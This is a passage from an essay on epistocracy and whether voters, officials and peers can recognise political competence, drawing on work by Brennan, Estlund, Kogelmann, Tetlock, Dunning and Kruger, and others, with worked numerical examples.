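Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, asks who would identify the competent voters. An examination for this purpose could use questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, or from the test that immigrants take to become citizens. It could also require a decent grade in the high-school Advanced Placement examinations in economics and political science. Officials with the relevant expertise would write it, so Kogelmann sets aside the question of how non-experts recognise experts. But somebody has to appoint these officials, and if elected politicians do it, the system still depends, at least at the start, on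 the voters whose competence is in doubt. The same problem arises if a quiz score determines the weight of each vote.

Kogelmann's main objection is that officials can't reliably test voters' motives. A voter could know economics, reason well and understand that racial segregation is wrong, and still vote for it out of prejudice. An examination can't detect the prejudice, because people would lie about their motives. Officials might look for signs of good motives, such as giving to charity, but some people give for the tax deduction and others can't afford to give. He concludes that nobody can identify fully competent voters. He grants that giving more power to partly competent voters might still improve on democracy, though he doubts it and thinks the question needs more evidence.

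The examination's factual questions also fail to test how well people choose whom to trust. In one of Brennan's own examples, Sally knows nothing about the candidates, but she knows that her sister is clever, reasonable and well qualified to judge them, so she votes as her sister does. Sally may well vote competently, yet she would fail the examination. If Hardwig is right about how much everyone depends on others, even those who pass will owe most of their political opinions to choices like Sally's.

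Brennan's veto council could strike down laws but could not make laws, appoint anyone or issue orders. Any citizen who passed a competence test could join, so the people who write the test would again have to know what competence is. Caplan has suggested letting the Council of Economic Advisers veto uneconomical laws. The president chooses these advisers, so an elected politician would have to recognise competence.

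The council can only block laws, but it can still do harm by blocking good ones. Suppose a legislature passes 100 laws, of which 70 are good. A council that judges 80% of good laws and 80% of bad ones correctly would block 24 of the 30 bad laws and 14 of the good ones. If it judged only 60% of each correctly, it would block 18 bad laws and 28 good ones. When good and bad laws matter equally, this council helps only if it is right more than 70% of the time, so it must judge laws better than the legislature does.

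### Estimating what informed voters would choose

An examination also changes who the voters are, because some groups pass at higher rates than others. Enlightened preference voting tries to correct for this by estimating how the whole public would vote if it were fully informed. Everyone votes, answers a quiz and gives details such as age, income and occupation. Statisticians then compare the votes of informed and uninformed people who are otherwise similar, and use the difference to make the estimate.

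Suppose a town of 1,000 voters is deciding whether to cut the property tax and pay for the cut by closing bus routes. Many renters have not heard that the routes would close.

| Group | Voters | Pass the quiz | Yes votes among those who pass | Yes votes among those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 600 | 150 | 20% | 60% |
| Homeowners | 400 | 250 | 80% | 80% |

In an ordinary vote, the proposal gets 30 + 270 votes from renters and 200 + 120 from homeowners, and wins with 62%. If only people who pass the quiz can vote, it gets 230 of 400 votes and wins with 57.5%, because homeowners are now a majority of the voters. The enlightened estimate assumes that all 600 renters would vote like the informed renters, and all 400 homeowners like the informed homeowners. The proposal then gets 120 + 320 = 440 votes, or 44%, and loses.

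Brennan's "simulated oracle", as Kogelmann describes it, applies the same idea more directly. Those who pass the test vote for themselves and for the members of their demographic group who failed. Each informed renter in the town would cast four votes and each informed homeowner 1.6, which would give the same result. A statistical model can take account of many more characteristics at once. The political scientist Scott Althaus used such a model to estimate the opinions of an American public with the same demographics but full political knowledge. Brennan cites Althaus's conclusion that these opinions differ systematically from those of the real public.

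The method works only if informed and uninformed people in the same group differ in nothing else that affects their votes. Perhaps the renters who passed the quiz knew about the bus routes because they ride the buses every day, while many of the others drive. The proposal wins after all if more than a third of the other renters would still vote yes after learning the facts. At 40%, for example, it gets 30 + 180 + 320 = 530 votes. Statisticians can add car ownership to the model, but they cannot be sure that they have included every difference that affects votes.

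So somebody has to recognise which facts a voter needs to know, and somebody has to recognise a good statistical model. The losers would also have to trust these people, because few people could check the model, whereas anyone can recount ballots. In the example, the council would have to announce that the tax cut had lost even though 62% of the town voted for it.

### Promotion and lotteries

All of these plans keep elections but change how much each vote counts. In *The China Model* (2015), the political theorist Daniel Bell instead defends choosing top leaders without competitive elections. Citizens would still elect local officials, but people seeking a career in higher government would have to pass demanding examinations and then earn promotion by governing smaller places well. Bell wants leaders with intellectual ability, social skill and virtue, and he thinks examinations mainly test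 intellectual ability. He presents this system as an ideal that China only partly achieves.

Here, superiors and colleagues judge who is competent, and they have two advantages over voters. They know the work, so even Plato's second premise doesn't rule them out as judges, and they can watch a candidate for decades. Suppose a good governor raises a province's growth by one percentage point a year more than a mediocre one does, while luck moves it up or down by about three points a year. After five years, the good governor has the higher average growth in about 70% of comparisons with a mediocre one. After twenty years in several posts, this rises to about 85%.

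But growth is only part of good government, and officials who know their promotion depends on it can neglect everything else or falsify the figures. Superiors may also promote loyal people over able ones. In a democracy, voters who notice the damage can remove the people in charge, but under Bell's system the public has no vote on the top leaders and depends on other officials to correct such mistakes.

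Ilya Somin, writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, suspects that the biggest shortcoming of epistocracy may be that nobody has the knowledge to make it work well. An enfranchisement lottery, in which citizens drawn by lot prepare for the vote, would need less of that knowledge because nobody would have to identify competent citizens in advance, though somebody would still have to choose the teachers and the reading. Lopez Guerra (2021) argues that there is insufficient reason to think the lottery would produce a less competent electorate than examinations or the simulated oracle.

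Other reformers want to fill the legislature by lot. *Kogelmann*, a post on the blog Equality by Lot (2026), presents a new paper by Kogelmann and calls it explicitly elitist. The paper examines the objection that ordinary citizens have lower cognitive ability than elected officials and would therefore govern worse. This is an argument from competence for keeping elections. If its premise is true, something in the present system already favours able people, whether because voters recognise them, parties nominate them or they are more likely to stand. But elected officials may be better mainly at gaining power, like the sailors in Plato's ship analogy.

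## The argument that expert rule fails even where experts exist

All plans for expert rule need somebody to identify the experts. The philosopher David Estlund argues that such plans would fail even if somebody had identified them correctly. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, breaks the case for epistocracy into three claims:

1. There are true standards for judging political decisions, and they do not depend on how anyone reached the decision.
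2. A relatively small number of people know these standards better than others do.
3. Their greater knowledge justifies giving them authority over everyone else.

Many democrats attack the first two claims, but Estlund accepts both. Anyone who denies the first must say that civil rights campaigners were confused when they demanded just laws, because no law would be just or unjust until a political process had settled the matter. The second claim requires only that some people know more than others, not that anybody is infallible. It could be true even if no two people agreed on who knew more.

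Estlund rejects the third claim. He calls the step from knowing better to having a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its right to command them must come from something else, and Estlund denies that expertise is enough. Even if a ruler's orders were wise, people might have no duty to obey them, and the ruler might have no right to jail those who refused.

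### What citizens could reasonably reject

Estlund explains that power over other people needs a justification acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. He does not require everyone's actual agreement, because a Nazi could then veto any decent government. He excludes crazy and vicious views and leaves open which others to exclude, but a mistaken view can still qualify. Even if the pope had direct access to God's will, Estlund says, it would not follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Likewise, if reasonable people doubt that someone is wise, their doubt defeats that person's claim to rule, even if the person is in fact wise.

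Reasonable people also doubt that democracies decide well. Estlund answers that equal voting is the default. A majority rules the minority on each issue, but unequal voting also puts some people formally and permanently under the rule of others, which needs a separate justification. Landa and Pevnick (2019), in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, object that elected officials rule everyone else too. Replacing officials regularly isn't enough to answer this objection, because a country that held an IQ test every four years and let only the top tenth vote would also change its rulers, and its system would still be objectionable. Landa and Pevnick instead defend elections as an acceptable way of putting especially competent people in power.

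Estlund does not think that fairness alone justifies democracy. Tossing a coin between two candidates would treat everyone equally, since nobody could affect the result, and would cost far less than an election. People prefer elections partly because they expect voters' opinions to be better than a coin toss. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer who privately believes that a convicted prisoner is innocent must not free him, partly because properly run trials tend to reach the right verdict. Democracy must also tend to reach the right decisions, though the tendency may be modest, and all qualified points of view must be able to acknowledge it.

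Estlund's argument depends heavily on the word "qualified", which he never fully defines. As Brennan suggests, if one person can reasonably reject every test of competence, it is hard to see why another cannot reasonably reject universal suffrage for failing to guarantee competent decisions. Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, argues that Estlund's objections would also rule out democracy and every other plausible system. One reply is that equal voting is the default. This defends equal voting against unequal voting, but it does not obviously defend elections against a legislature of citizens drawn by lot, since a lottery doesn't rank anybody above anybody else.

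### The demographic objection

Estlund regards Mill's proposal to give the educated extra votes as the hardest to answer, because hardly any reasonable person denies that education helps people to govern. He accepts that a better-educated population would rule better, but denies that everyone must therefore accept that the educated part of today's population would rule better than the whole. His demographic objection is that the educated may also be richer or more prejudiced, which could cancel the benefit of their education. For example, literacy tests in the American South kept many poor black citizens from voting, which excluded their perspective on one of the country's worst injustices. Estlund thinks this would have damaged decisions even if the remaining voters had tried to give everyone's interests full weight.

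A state could try to correct the imbalance by giving the extra votes to a sample of educated people with the same mix of race, class and gender as the country. Estlund replies that the sample might still contain too many racists, which nobody could realistically check. An objector might also suspect a bias without naming one. Estlund doubts that such a suspicion is unreasonable enough to ignore, given the history of privileged electorates. His argument seems to prove too much, because people could suspect an unnamed bias in any selected group, including judges.

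In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens restate the objection as a more precise statistical point. Statins lower a person's risk of heart disease, but people who take them may still have a higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people at high risk. Similarly, learning the material for a voting examination could make everyone 10 percentage points more likely to choose the better candidate. The people who learn it could still be worse judges than the people who don't, if strong partisans are worse judges to begin with and more likely to learn it.

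| Voters | Right without the knowledge | Right with it | Share of those who fail | Share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong partisans | 35% | 45% | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone else | 55% | 65% | 80% | 20% |

The people who pass are right 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 65% = 49% of the time, and the people who fail are right 51% of the time. The examination would select the worse voters, even though the knowledge it tests makes everyone who has it a better voter. The assumption about partisans has some support, since Kogelmann cites research finding that the most politically knowledgeable people also tend to be extremely partisan.

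Selection can also work the other way. People who study politics may already be more careful thinkers before they start, just as people who take up running are often already healthier than others. Ingham and Wiens conclude only that nobody has good reason to expect the average voter in an epistocracy to choose better. That rightly puts the burden of proof on the epistocrat, who wants to take votes away. But showing that an examination would make elections worse would require evidence about actual voters.

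### Brennan's replies

Brennan answers that he never relied on Estlund's third claim, because *The Right to a Competent Electorate* argues only that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling. But disqualifying some voters also gives the rest more power over them. If 400 of a town's 1,000 voters pass an examination and the others lose their votes, each remaining voter's share of the voting power rises from 1/1,000 to 1/400. The 400 now rule 600 people who have no say, which is the relationship Estlund wants justified.

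Brennan also grants, for the sake of argument, that reasonable people could reject any examination. But he replies that they could reject the voting age on Estlund's grounds too, since adults might be biased against children and, for example, run up public debts that the children will have to repay. He concludes that a good examination would be a smaller injustice than universal suffrage, which he puts in the same class as enforcing the verdicts of his incompetent juries. That comparison is doubtful, because we know that the juries are incompetent but don't know this about most individual voters.

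According to Kogelmann, Brennan himself expects that those who passed an exam to qualify to vote in the United States today would be disproportionately white, well-off, educated, employed men. Brennan compares the exam with requiring surgeons to have medical degrees. He argues that if past oppression keeps some groups out of medical school, the oppression is unjust, but the requirement isn't. However, an excluded group can still benefit from good surgeons, while it may need votes to be treated well by politicians. Kogelmann notes that 70.9% of eligible white voters and 58.4% of other eligible voters voted in the 2020 American election. But politicians who badly mistreat a group with low turnout risk bringing its members to the polls, a risk they don't run with people who cannot vote.

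Brennan's later paper, *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (Brennan 2018), argues that some forms of epistocracy escape the demographic objection and that the objection to the others rests on questionable empirical assumptions. Enlightened preference voting, for instance, corrects for race and income, which statisticians can record, but it doesn't deal with the partisans in the table unless someone can also measure partisanship.

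### Does the recognition problem defeat epistocracy?

A more direct argument against epistocracy does not rely on a theory of reasonable objections. If non-experts can recognise experts, they can elect governments that appoint experts and dismiss them when they fail, so the experts need no political power of their own. If non-experts cannot recognise experts, they have no reason to accept one claimant's rule over another's, and the claimants will end up certifying themselves. The public's ignorance therefore does not support epistocracy in either case.

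The second half is compatible with a few wise, self-certified experts seizing power and ruling superbly. But nobody outside the group would have had good reason to support them instead of an equally confident group of fools. Similarly, Williams holds in *The Problem of Political Credibility* that political authority is credible only if the public can become reasonably confident in it.

An epistocrat can reply that intermediaries between experts and novices could identify who is competent. Kogelmann expects expert officials to identify competent voters, and Nguyen's partial experts can find people better than themselves. Suppose the public picks a competent selection panel 60% of the time. A competent panel picks a competent ruler 90% of the time, and an incompetent panel does so half the time. The ruler is competent in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% of cases, compared with 60% if the public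 chose rulers directly with the same skill. A panel therefore helps, but an elected government can appoint one too. If the panel answers to nobody, people have to trust it as blindly as they would otherwise have to trust the rulers.

Examinations still require some trust. Anyone can count correct answers but, as Brennan concedes, a ruling party could design the examination to favour its own supporters. Gibbons thinks in *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture* that critics exaggerate how easy this would be, because courts could strike down a rigged examination and opposition parties could teach their supporters what they needed to pass. He concedes that the danger remains serious, but argues that it counts against many other institutions too.

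These safeguards have limits. Judges can protect the examination only if they are independent of the government and can tell a fair examination from an unfair one. And if parties drill their supporters in the answers, passing becomes much weaker evidence of competence.

Perhaps people can recognise competent technicians but not competent rulers. The Athenians in Plato's story laughed at false shipbuilders but let any shoemaker advise them on politics. Landa and Pevnick observe, in explaining a standard objection to epistocracy, that reasonable people can agree on who is qualified to fly an aeroplane while disagreeing on who is qualified to govern. An elected government might then have excellent engineers and foolish ministers. This is plausible, but it doesn't support epistocracy, because people who can't recognise good rulers can't recognise good epistocrats either. It could support giving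 technicians more power within their own fields, but those fields seldom cover a whole decision. An epidemiologist can estimate how many lives a school closure would save, but epidemiology can't settle how many weeks of lessons that is worth.

The best reply to this argument is that voters know who the experts are but ignore them. Most people who blame foreign aid for a weak economy could probably find an economist, and might even guess that the economist would disagree. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter loses almost nothing by holding a false belief they enjoy. Kogelmann compares voters with sports fans, who cheer because they enjoy it, not because they expect to change the score. If this is right, elected governments could appoint the best experts but will often lose votes by following their advice.

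People who know this about themselves might hand over some decisions in advance, as someone going to a party might give a friend the car keys. Many countries have done something like this with central banks. The arrangement depends on the public being able to recognise experts when it sets the institution up. If a later majority can easily take the power back, it can do so just when it wants to ignore good advice. If taking it back is hard, the arrangement binds people who never agreed to it, and they may be stuck with experts who turn out to be wrong. The recognition argument does not settle how hard it should be to take the power back.

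### The same problem in a democracy

Voters who can't recognise experts will also struggle to elect ministers who can. Ingham and Wiens accept that their objection gives no reason to favour universal suffrage, since they leave open which electorate would choose better. Anyone who proposed replacing a well-run epistocracy with a democracy would face similar doubts about the new voters' biases.

Voters can remove a bad government even if they could not have known in advance that it would be bad. Suppose half of all possible governments are competent and voters choose among them at random. A competent government suffers a visible disaster in 10% of its terms, and an incompetent one in 40%. Voters vote out any government that has a disaster and choose again at random. Half of the replacements are competent, so in each term a competent government has a 5% chance of being replaced by an incompetent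 one, and an incompetent government has a 20% chance of being replaced by a competent one. In the long run, the country has a competent government 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80% of the time. Rulers who certified themselves, and whom nobody could remove, would have a 50% chance of being competent.

This advantage depends on voters seeing the failures. If disasters are equally common under both kinds of government, or if the damage appears decades later, dismissing governments does little or no good. Landa and Pevnick also describe an effect that doesn't depend on choosing the right people. Officials who want to stay in office have reason to develop abilities they would not have developed as private citizens. Landa and Pevnick say well-designed institutions could achieve this, but admit that many existing democracies have largely failed to.

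The recognition argument therefore establishes less than its either-or form suggests. It defeats the claim that experts should rule because the public can't identify them, since a public that can't identify experts has no good way to choose them as rulers. But it leaves open the possibility that people know who the experts are and ignore them. It also doesn't show that democracies choose well, and it favours them mainly where failures are visible.

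### Are there political experts to find?

Both Estlund and the epistocrats assume that some people are much better than others at political judgement. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested one part of this assumption in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s onwards, he collected forecasts from 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. A typical question offered three possible futures, such as growth staying the same, rising or falling, and the expert gave a probability for each. Tetlock gathered more than 80,000 of these probabilities and compared them with what happened.

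On average, the experts did little better than if they had given each of the three possible outcomes the same probability, and by some measures they did worse. People forecasting in their own specialty were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields. Simple rules that extended recent trends did at least as well as the experts, and formal statistical models did clearly better. The experts did beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing. The more accurate experts tended to draw on many ideas and doubt themselves, rather than explain everything by one big theory. The experts whom journalists consulted most were, if anything, less accurate than the rest.

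An expert with real knowledge can still score worse at forecasting than someone who knows nothing. A common way to score a forecast is to take the difference between each probability and what happened (1 for the future that occurred and 0 for the others), square the differences and add them up. Lower scores are better. With three possible futures, giving each a probability of one third always scores 0.67. An expert who gives 80% to one future and 10% to each of the others scores 0.06 when her favourite occurs and 1.46 when it doesn't. If her favourites occur half the time, compared with a third of the time for guesses, her average is 0.76. She is so overconfident that ignoring her and assuming equal chances would score better.

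An epistocrat can answer that Tetlock asked about events that were hard to predict, while governments also need easier knowledge, such as what happens when a state prints too much money. Tetlock's later work gives a better answer. From 2011 to 2015 he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led a team in a forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the American intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers forecast political and economic events, usually less than a year ahead. The researchers put the best 2% or so, whom they called superforecasters, into teams of their own. Most of them stayed near the top the following year, which luck alone would not explain, although working with other good forecasters probably helped. A short training course in probability also made ordinary volunteers more accurate.

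Some people have lasting skill at political forecasting, and many of them are not reputed experts. A forecasting tournament is also harder to rig than Brennan's examination, because nobody knows the answers when the questions are set, although an official could still choose questions that suit one side. But most policy questions are conditional. A minister wants to know what unemployment will be with and without a rise in the minimum wage, and only one of these forecasts can ever be checked directly. Someone who is good at predicting election results may have no special skill at choosing policies.

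The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman doubts that anyone has enough of that skill. In *Power Without Knowledge* (2019), he argues that policymakers need to know which social problems are real and important, what causes them, which measures would work, and what those measures' costs and unintended effects would be. Most of this requires predicting how people will behave. People act on their own ideas about their situation, and these ideas differ in ways that an official cannot see. If a nursery starts fining parents who collect their children late, some will hurry, while others will decide that they are now paying for extra time. Friedman makes the same objection to ordinary citizens who vote for solutions to social problems. An essay published by the Niskanen Center also treats this as a serious problem for voters who want to serve the common good. Friedman prefers to give people more freedom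 to leave arrangements that do not suit them.

An epistocrat can reply that large groups are often more predictable than their members. Officials can't know which smokers will quit when cigarette prices rise, but they can estimate how many will. They can also try a measure in a few towns before extending it to the country. These methods work best for measures that resemble earlier ones and whose effects appear quickly. Friedman's objection is stronger for a new constitution or a major change in welfare policy, which may have few precedents.

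The philosopher Julian Reiss thinks Friedman gives up on prediction too soon, but like Friedman he expects experts to keep disagreeing. In *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts* (2019), he argues that there is no uncontroversial social scientific knowledge, so experts need checks on their power rather than more of it. In *Why Do Experts Disagree?*, he traces lasting disagreement partly to the mixing of facts with values. Inflation is a simple example. Suppose rents rise by 10% and all other prices by 2%. A household that spends half its income on rent faces inflation of 6%, and one that spends a tenth on rent faces 2.8%. A statistician who reports a single figure for the country has to decide how much each household should count, and can't decide that using economics alone.

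The epistocrat answers that experts disagree more deeply on some questions than on others. The economists in the 1996 survey, for instance, were nearly unanimous about foreign aid. A council of economists could decide only questions on which nearly all economists agree, while voters chose the country's aims. This would meet much of Reiss's objection, but the council would have little to do in the disputes that divide a country most, because experts usually disagree about those too. Somebody would also have to decide which questions the experts had settled.

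## Do people pick competent experts and leaders?

Researchers can test Plato's claim that only someone with a skill can recognise it in others by using a subject with known right answers, such as grammar. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave 84 Cornell University students 20 questions on the grammar of standard written English and asked them to guess how they had done compared with their classmates. The 17 students in the bottom quarter scored at the 10th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 61st.

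Four to six weeks later these 17 students came back, along with 19 from the top quarter. Each marked the tests of five classmates, whose scores were as varied as the whole class's. The high scorers' marks correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, and the low scorers' at 0.37. High scorers misjudged each test by about 1.8 questions and low scorers by about 3.5. Both groups then looked at their own tests again and made a second guess at their rank.

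| Group | Guessed percentile before marking | After marking | Actual percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 61st | 65th | 10th |
| High scorers | 70th | 80th | 89th |

The high scorers had assumed that their classmates knew the same answers, and they corrected this when they saw the mistakes. The low scorers had seen tests much better than their own but did not lower their guesses, which rose slightly, though the rise could easily be chance. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning 2011) reports a similar result among medical students who watched recordings of other students interviewing patients. The best students then raised their opinion of their own interviewing, bringing it closer to their supervisors' opinion, while the worst students did not change their opinion of their own.

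The low scorers were poor judges of grammar, but a correlation of 0.37 is well above zero. The average mark of five low scorers would be about as accurate as the mark of one high scorer, unless the low scorers shared the same misconceptions, as classmates may well do. With only 36 students, the difference between the two groups is barely statistically significant. The experiment supports Plato's third premise, that judging the content takes the skill, but because the markers saw only the answers, it does not test whether people can do better by using indirect signs.

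A little teaching seems to help people judge competence. In another experiment, Kruger and Dunning gave 140 students ten logic puzzles about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Half the students then had a short lesson on solving such puzzles. According to Dunning, the weakest students who had the lesson then rated their performance 19 percentile points lower than they had before it. They were judging their own answers to a puzzle with one main trick, so the lesson probably helped them more than a short course on surgery would help a patient choose a surgeon.

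### The statistical objection

Most of the criticism of Kruger and Dunning concerns what people believe about themselves. Suppose that nobody in the grammar class had any idea of their rank, and everyone guessed the 65th percentile because people like to think they are a bit above average. The low scorers would have overestimated themselves by 55 points and the high scorers underestimated themselves by 24. The real figures were 51 and 19. So the pattern could appear even if good students knew no more about their own rank than bad ones.

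Krueger and Mueller's *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002) made this objection early on, attributing the effect to regression to the mean combined with people's tendency to think they are above average. Luck adds to the effect, because a student who happens to get unfamiliar questions scores worse than usual, lands in the bottom group and looks overconfident for having guessed her usual score. According to The Psychologist, Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala complain that the typical study uses the same test score both to group people and to measure their overconfidence.

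Dunning answers that calling the pattern regression to the mean only renames it, because the critic still has to explain why people's guesses correlate so weakly with their actual scores. He also reports that correcting for luck in the test scores made little difference. In another study, researchers offered students $30 for guessing their score to within 5%, and $100 for guessing it exactly. The money did not make their guesses more accurate, and nobody won the $100. This is good evidence that the students were not just boasting, but it does not show that low scorers have less insight than high scorers.

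Two later studies addressed that question with better statistics and reached different answers. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, repeated the grammar and logic studies with about 4,000 people each. A model in which low scorers are worse at telling whether an answer is right fit the data better than one in which everyone is equally good at it. But the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* reported an analysis of large replication datasets that allowed for chance in both the scores and the guesses, and found that the most able people were the most overconfident.

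People who know that they are ignorant about politics can ask someone better informed. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge*, reports a fairly encouraging study in which people who knew little about politics generally admitted it. In a German survey about farming, reported in *Do opinion leaders know more?* (2026), 1,045 of 2,022 people were overconfident, but the researchers warn that this is not enough to establish the Dunning–Kruger effect. People may well be more modest about subjects they know are complicated.

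The statistical objection hardly affects the marking experiment. The students were grouped by a grammar test they had taken weeks earlier, and they were marking other people's work. If luck put some students in the wrong group, the two groups' marking would have looked more alike.

### Why the best are harder to see

Dunning told Live Science that in such experiments people readily agree on who the worst performers are but fail to recognise the best. The article gives no figures, but an example can show how this could happen. Suppose a test has 14 easy questions and 6 hard ones. A marker knows the answers to the easy ones but believes a popular mistake about each hard one. Everyone who gets a hard question wrong gives the same wrong answer she would, and she marks an answer as right whenever it matches her own.

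| Student | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | True score | Her mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Average | 13 | 0 | 13 | 19 |
| Best | 14 | 6 | 20 | 14 |

She correctly puts the weak student last but ranks the average student above the best one, and other markers with the same misconceptions will agree with her. If she skipped the hard questions because she had no opinion on them, she would put the best student first, though by only one mark. Because of her misconceptions, she penalises the best student for being right, whereas voters in Nagel's model of elections simply cannot recognise ability above their own.

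Real errors also differ in how easy they are to see. In one study that Dunning describes, first-year nursing students dressed a wound and then watched a recording of themselves. They noticed about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, while their instructors noticed more than six. The students caught 92% of the mistakes with gloves but only 15% of those with swabs. A patient who had learned how nurses should use gloves could probably reject the clumsiest nurse, but would not notice what made another nurse excellent.

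Dunning (2015) concludes in *On Identifying Human Capital* that organisations have trouble recognising their most expert members, and that asking a crowd can mislead when too few of its members can identify the best idea. These conclusions are less convincing in fields that Nguyen would call obvious, such as sprinting.

### Experts' opinions of one another

If outsiders fail to recognise the best experts, they could ask other experts who the best are. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested this on 123 people in medicine, epidemiology, animal and plant health, and ecology, who attended six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. After brief introductions, each participant privately rated everyone in their workshop, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer questions about its subject. The participants then answered five to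 ten such questions, compared their answers with the group's, and answered again.

The participants largely agreed on who the experts were. People's ratings of themselves correlated at 0.68 to 0.94 with the ratings they received, even when most people in the room were strangers. People with more years of experience got higher ratings. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. In the final round, the correlation between ratings and accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.47, and none of the six was statistically significant.

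Burgman and colleagues conclude that status cannot identify the accurate people, which is somewhat stronger than their data support. In a workshop of 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, and a handful of questions gives only a rough measure of each person's accuracy. The highly rated experts did better in the final round in five of the six workshops, though in one of those five the difference was almost zero. The average correlation, weighted by group size, is about 0.18 in their favour, which could still be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that status is a weak guide to who is best within a group of professionals. Burgman and colleagues accept that experts generally estimate facts in their field better than laypeople do, and their study does not show that a medical degree fails to distinguish doctors from everyone else.

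Each group had at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate, but only the test revealed who it was. A customer often doesn't need to find that person, because the average of the group's answers after discussion was about as good as the best-regarded expert's, or better. The exception was one workshop where the best-regarded expert came second out of 20 and slightly beat the average.

Burgman later took part in a project for the American intelligence services in which five groups worked independently. He says in Pursuit's *Harnessing the power of experts* that all five found that experience, publications and status did not predict performance. Tetlock's superforecasters likewise stood out for their scores, not their reputations. Weather forecasters do improve with experience, but they find out within days whether they were right. Experts in other fields may dislike being tested,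 though only one of the 124 people at Burgman's workshops refused to let the researchers use their answers.

### Students and their teachers

Students spend months with a teacher, so they seem as well placed to judge teaching as Aristotle's householder is to judge a house. Nearly all North American universities ask students to rate their teachers, and many use the ratings in decisions on pay and promotion. The best test of these ratings uses a course in which each teacher takes a separate group of students and all the groups sit the same final exam. If students can recognise good teaching, groups with highly rated teachers should do better in the exam.

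A 1981 review by Peter Cohen found a correlation of 0.43 between students' ratings of their teachers and exam results, and universities relied on it for decades. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) covered 97 studies and found a much weaker relationship.

| Studies | Correlation between ratings and learning | After correcting for small studies |
|---|---|---|
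| All 97 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| The 34 that allowed for students' earlier ability or knowledge | 0.16 | −0.06 |

The last figure is not statistically different from zero. The correction matters because many of the studies compared ten groups or fewer. With ten groups, a correlation has to be above about 0.63 to be significant, but with a hundred it only has to be above 0.20. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will mostly be ones that overestimate the correlation. In the three largest studies, which had 190, 119 and 85 groups, the average correlations were 0.04, −0.26 and −0.09.

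No correction of this kind is exact, and Uttl and colleagues got values from −0.03 to 0.08 when they tried other methods on the 34 better studies. Final exams also don't measure some of what a good teacher gives students, such as an interest in the subject. But if students were good judges of how much they learn from a teacher, studies should have found a clearer relationship by now. Gilbert and Gilbert (*Student evaluations of teaching do not reflect student learning*, 2025) reach the same conclusion from a new observational study.

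Scott Carrell and James West found a possible reason at the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns students to teachers at random. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), they report that teachers got better ratings when their students did well in the introductory course, but worse ratings when their students did well in the more advanced courses that followed. The students seem to have rewarded teaching for its immediate benefits, a shared error like that of the children who preferred Plato's pastry cook to the doctor.

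### Judging candidates by their faces

Voters usually have much less information than students do. Todorov and colleagues (2005), in *Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes*, showed people photographs of the winner and the runner-up in American congressional races and asked which of the two looked more competent. They discarded the answers of anyone who recognised a face. The candidate who looked more competent had won 71.6% of the Senate races and 66.8% of the House races. When people saw the photographs for only one second, they still picked the winner as more competent in about 68% of the Senate races.

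*Predicting Elections: Child's Play!* (Antonakis and Dalgas, 2009) reports a study in which 681 children in Switzerland, aged 5 to 13, saw the faces of candidates from run-offs in the 2002 French parliamentary elections. In a game based on Odysseus's voyage from Troy, the children said which of two candidates they would want as captain of their boat. They chose the election winner about 71% of the time. Adults who judged the candidates' competence did about as well, so they did not need any experience of politics to see what they saw in the faces.

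Neither study measured the candidates' actual competence, and neither shows that faces decide 70% of elections, because strong parties may run impressive-looking candidates where they expect to win anyway. Atkinson, Enos and Hill (2009), in *Candidate Faces and Election Outcomes*, found that challenging parties ran more competent-looking candidates in closer races. After adjusting for this, they estimated that a Senate challenger's face shifted the vote by about 4 percentage points among independents and 1 to 3 among partisans. This effect did not change the winner in any of the 99 Senate races they studied.

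Candidates' faces affect some votes. Shortly before real elections, Ahler and colleagues (2017), in *Face Value?*, randomly gave voters ballots with or without photographs of the candidates. The photographs increased support for the better-looking candidates. In general elections, they affected only voters who knew little about politics. In primaries, where the candidates belong to the same party and party labels don't help voters choose, they affected well-informed voters too.

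### Who gets elected in Sweden

If voters chose largely by appearance, elected politicians might be no abler than anyone else. Sweden has unusually good data on this because, for decades, nearly all young men took the army's enlistment tests. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó and colleagues (2017) matched the results to records of local and national politicians. The tests scored each man's cognitive ability from 1 to 9, and a psychologist interviewed him and scored his capacity for leadership.

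Politicians scored higher than the population on both measures of competence, and those in more powerful offices scored higher still. Members of parliament were more than half a standard deviation above average in cognitive ability, which puts the typical member above about 70% of Swedish men. That is well above the winners in Nagel's simulation, who were barely above average, but well below what Sweden could get by recruiting only its top scorers. Politicians also scored higher than their own siblings, and they came from rich and poor families in roughly the same proportions as everyone else. So Sweden's politicians were not abler simply because they came from the upper classes.

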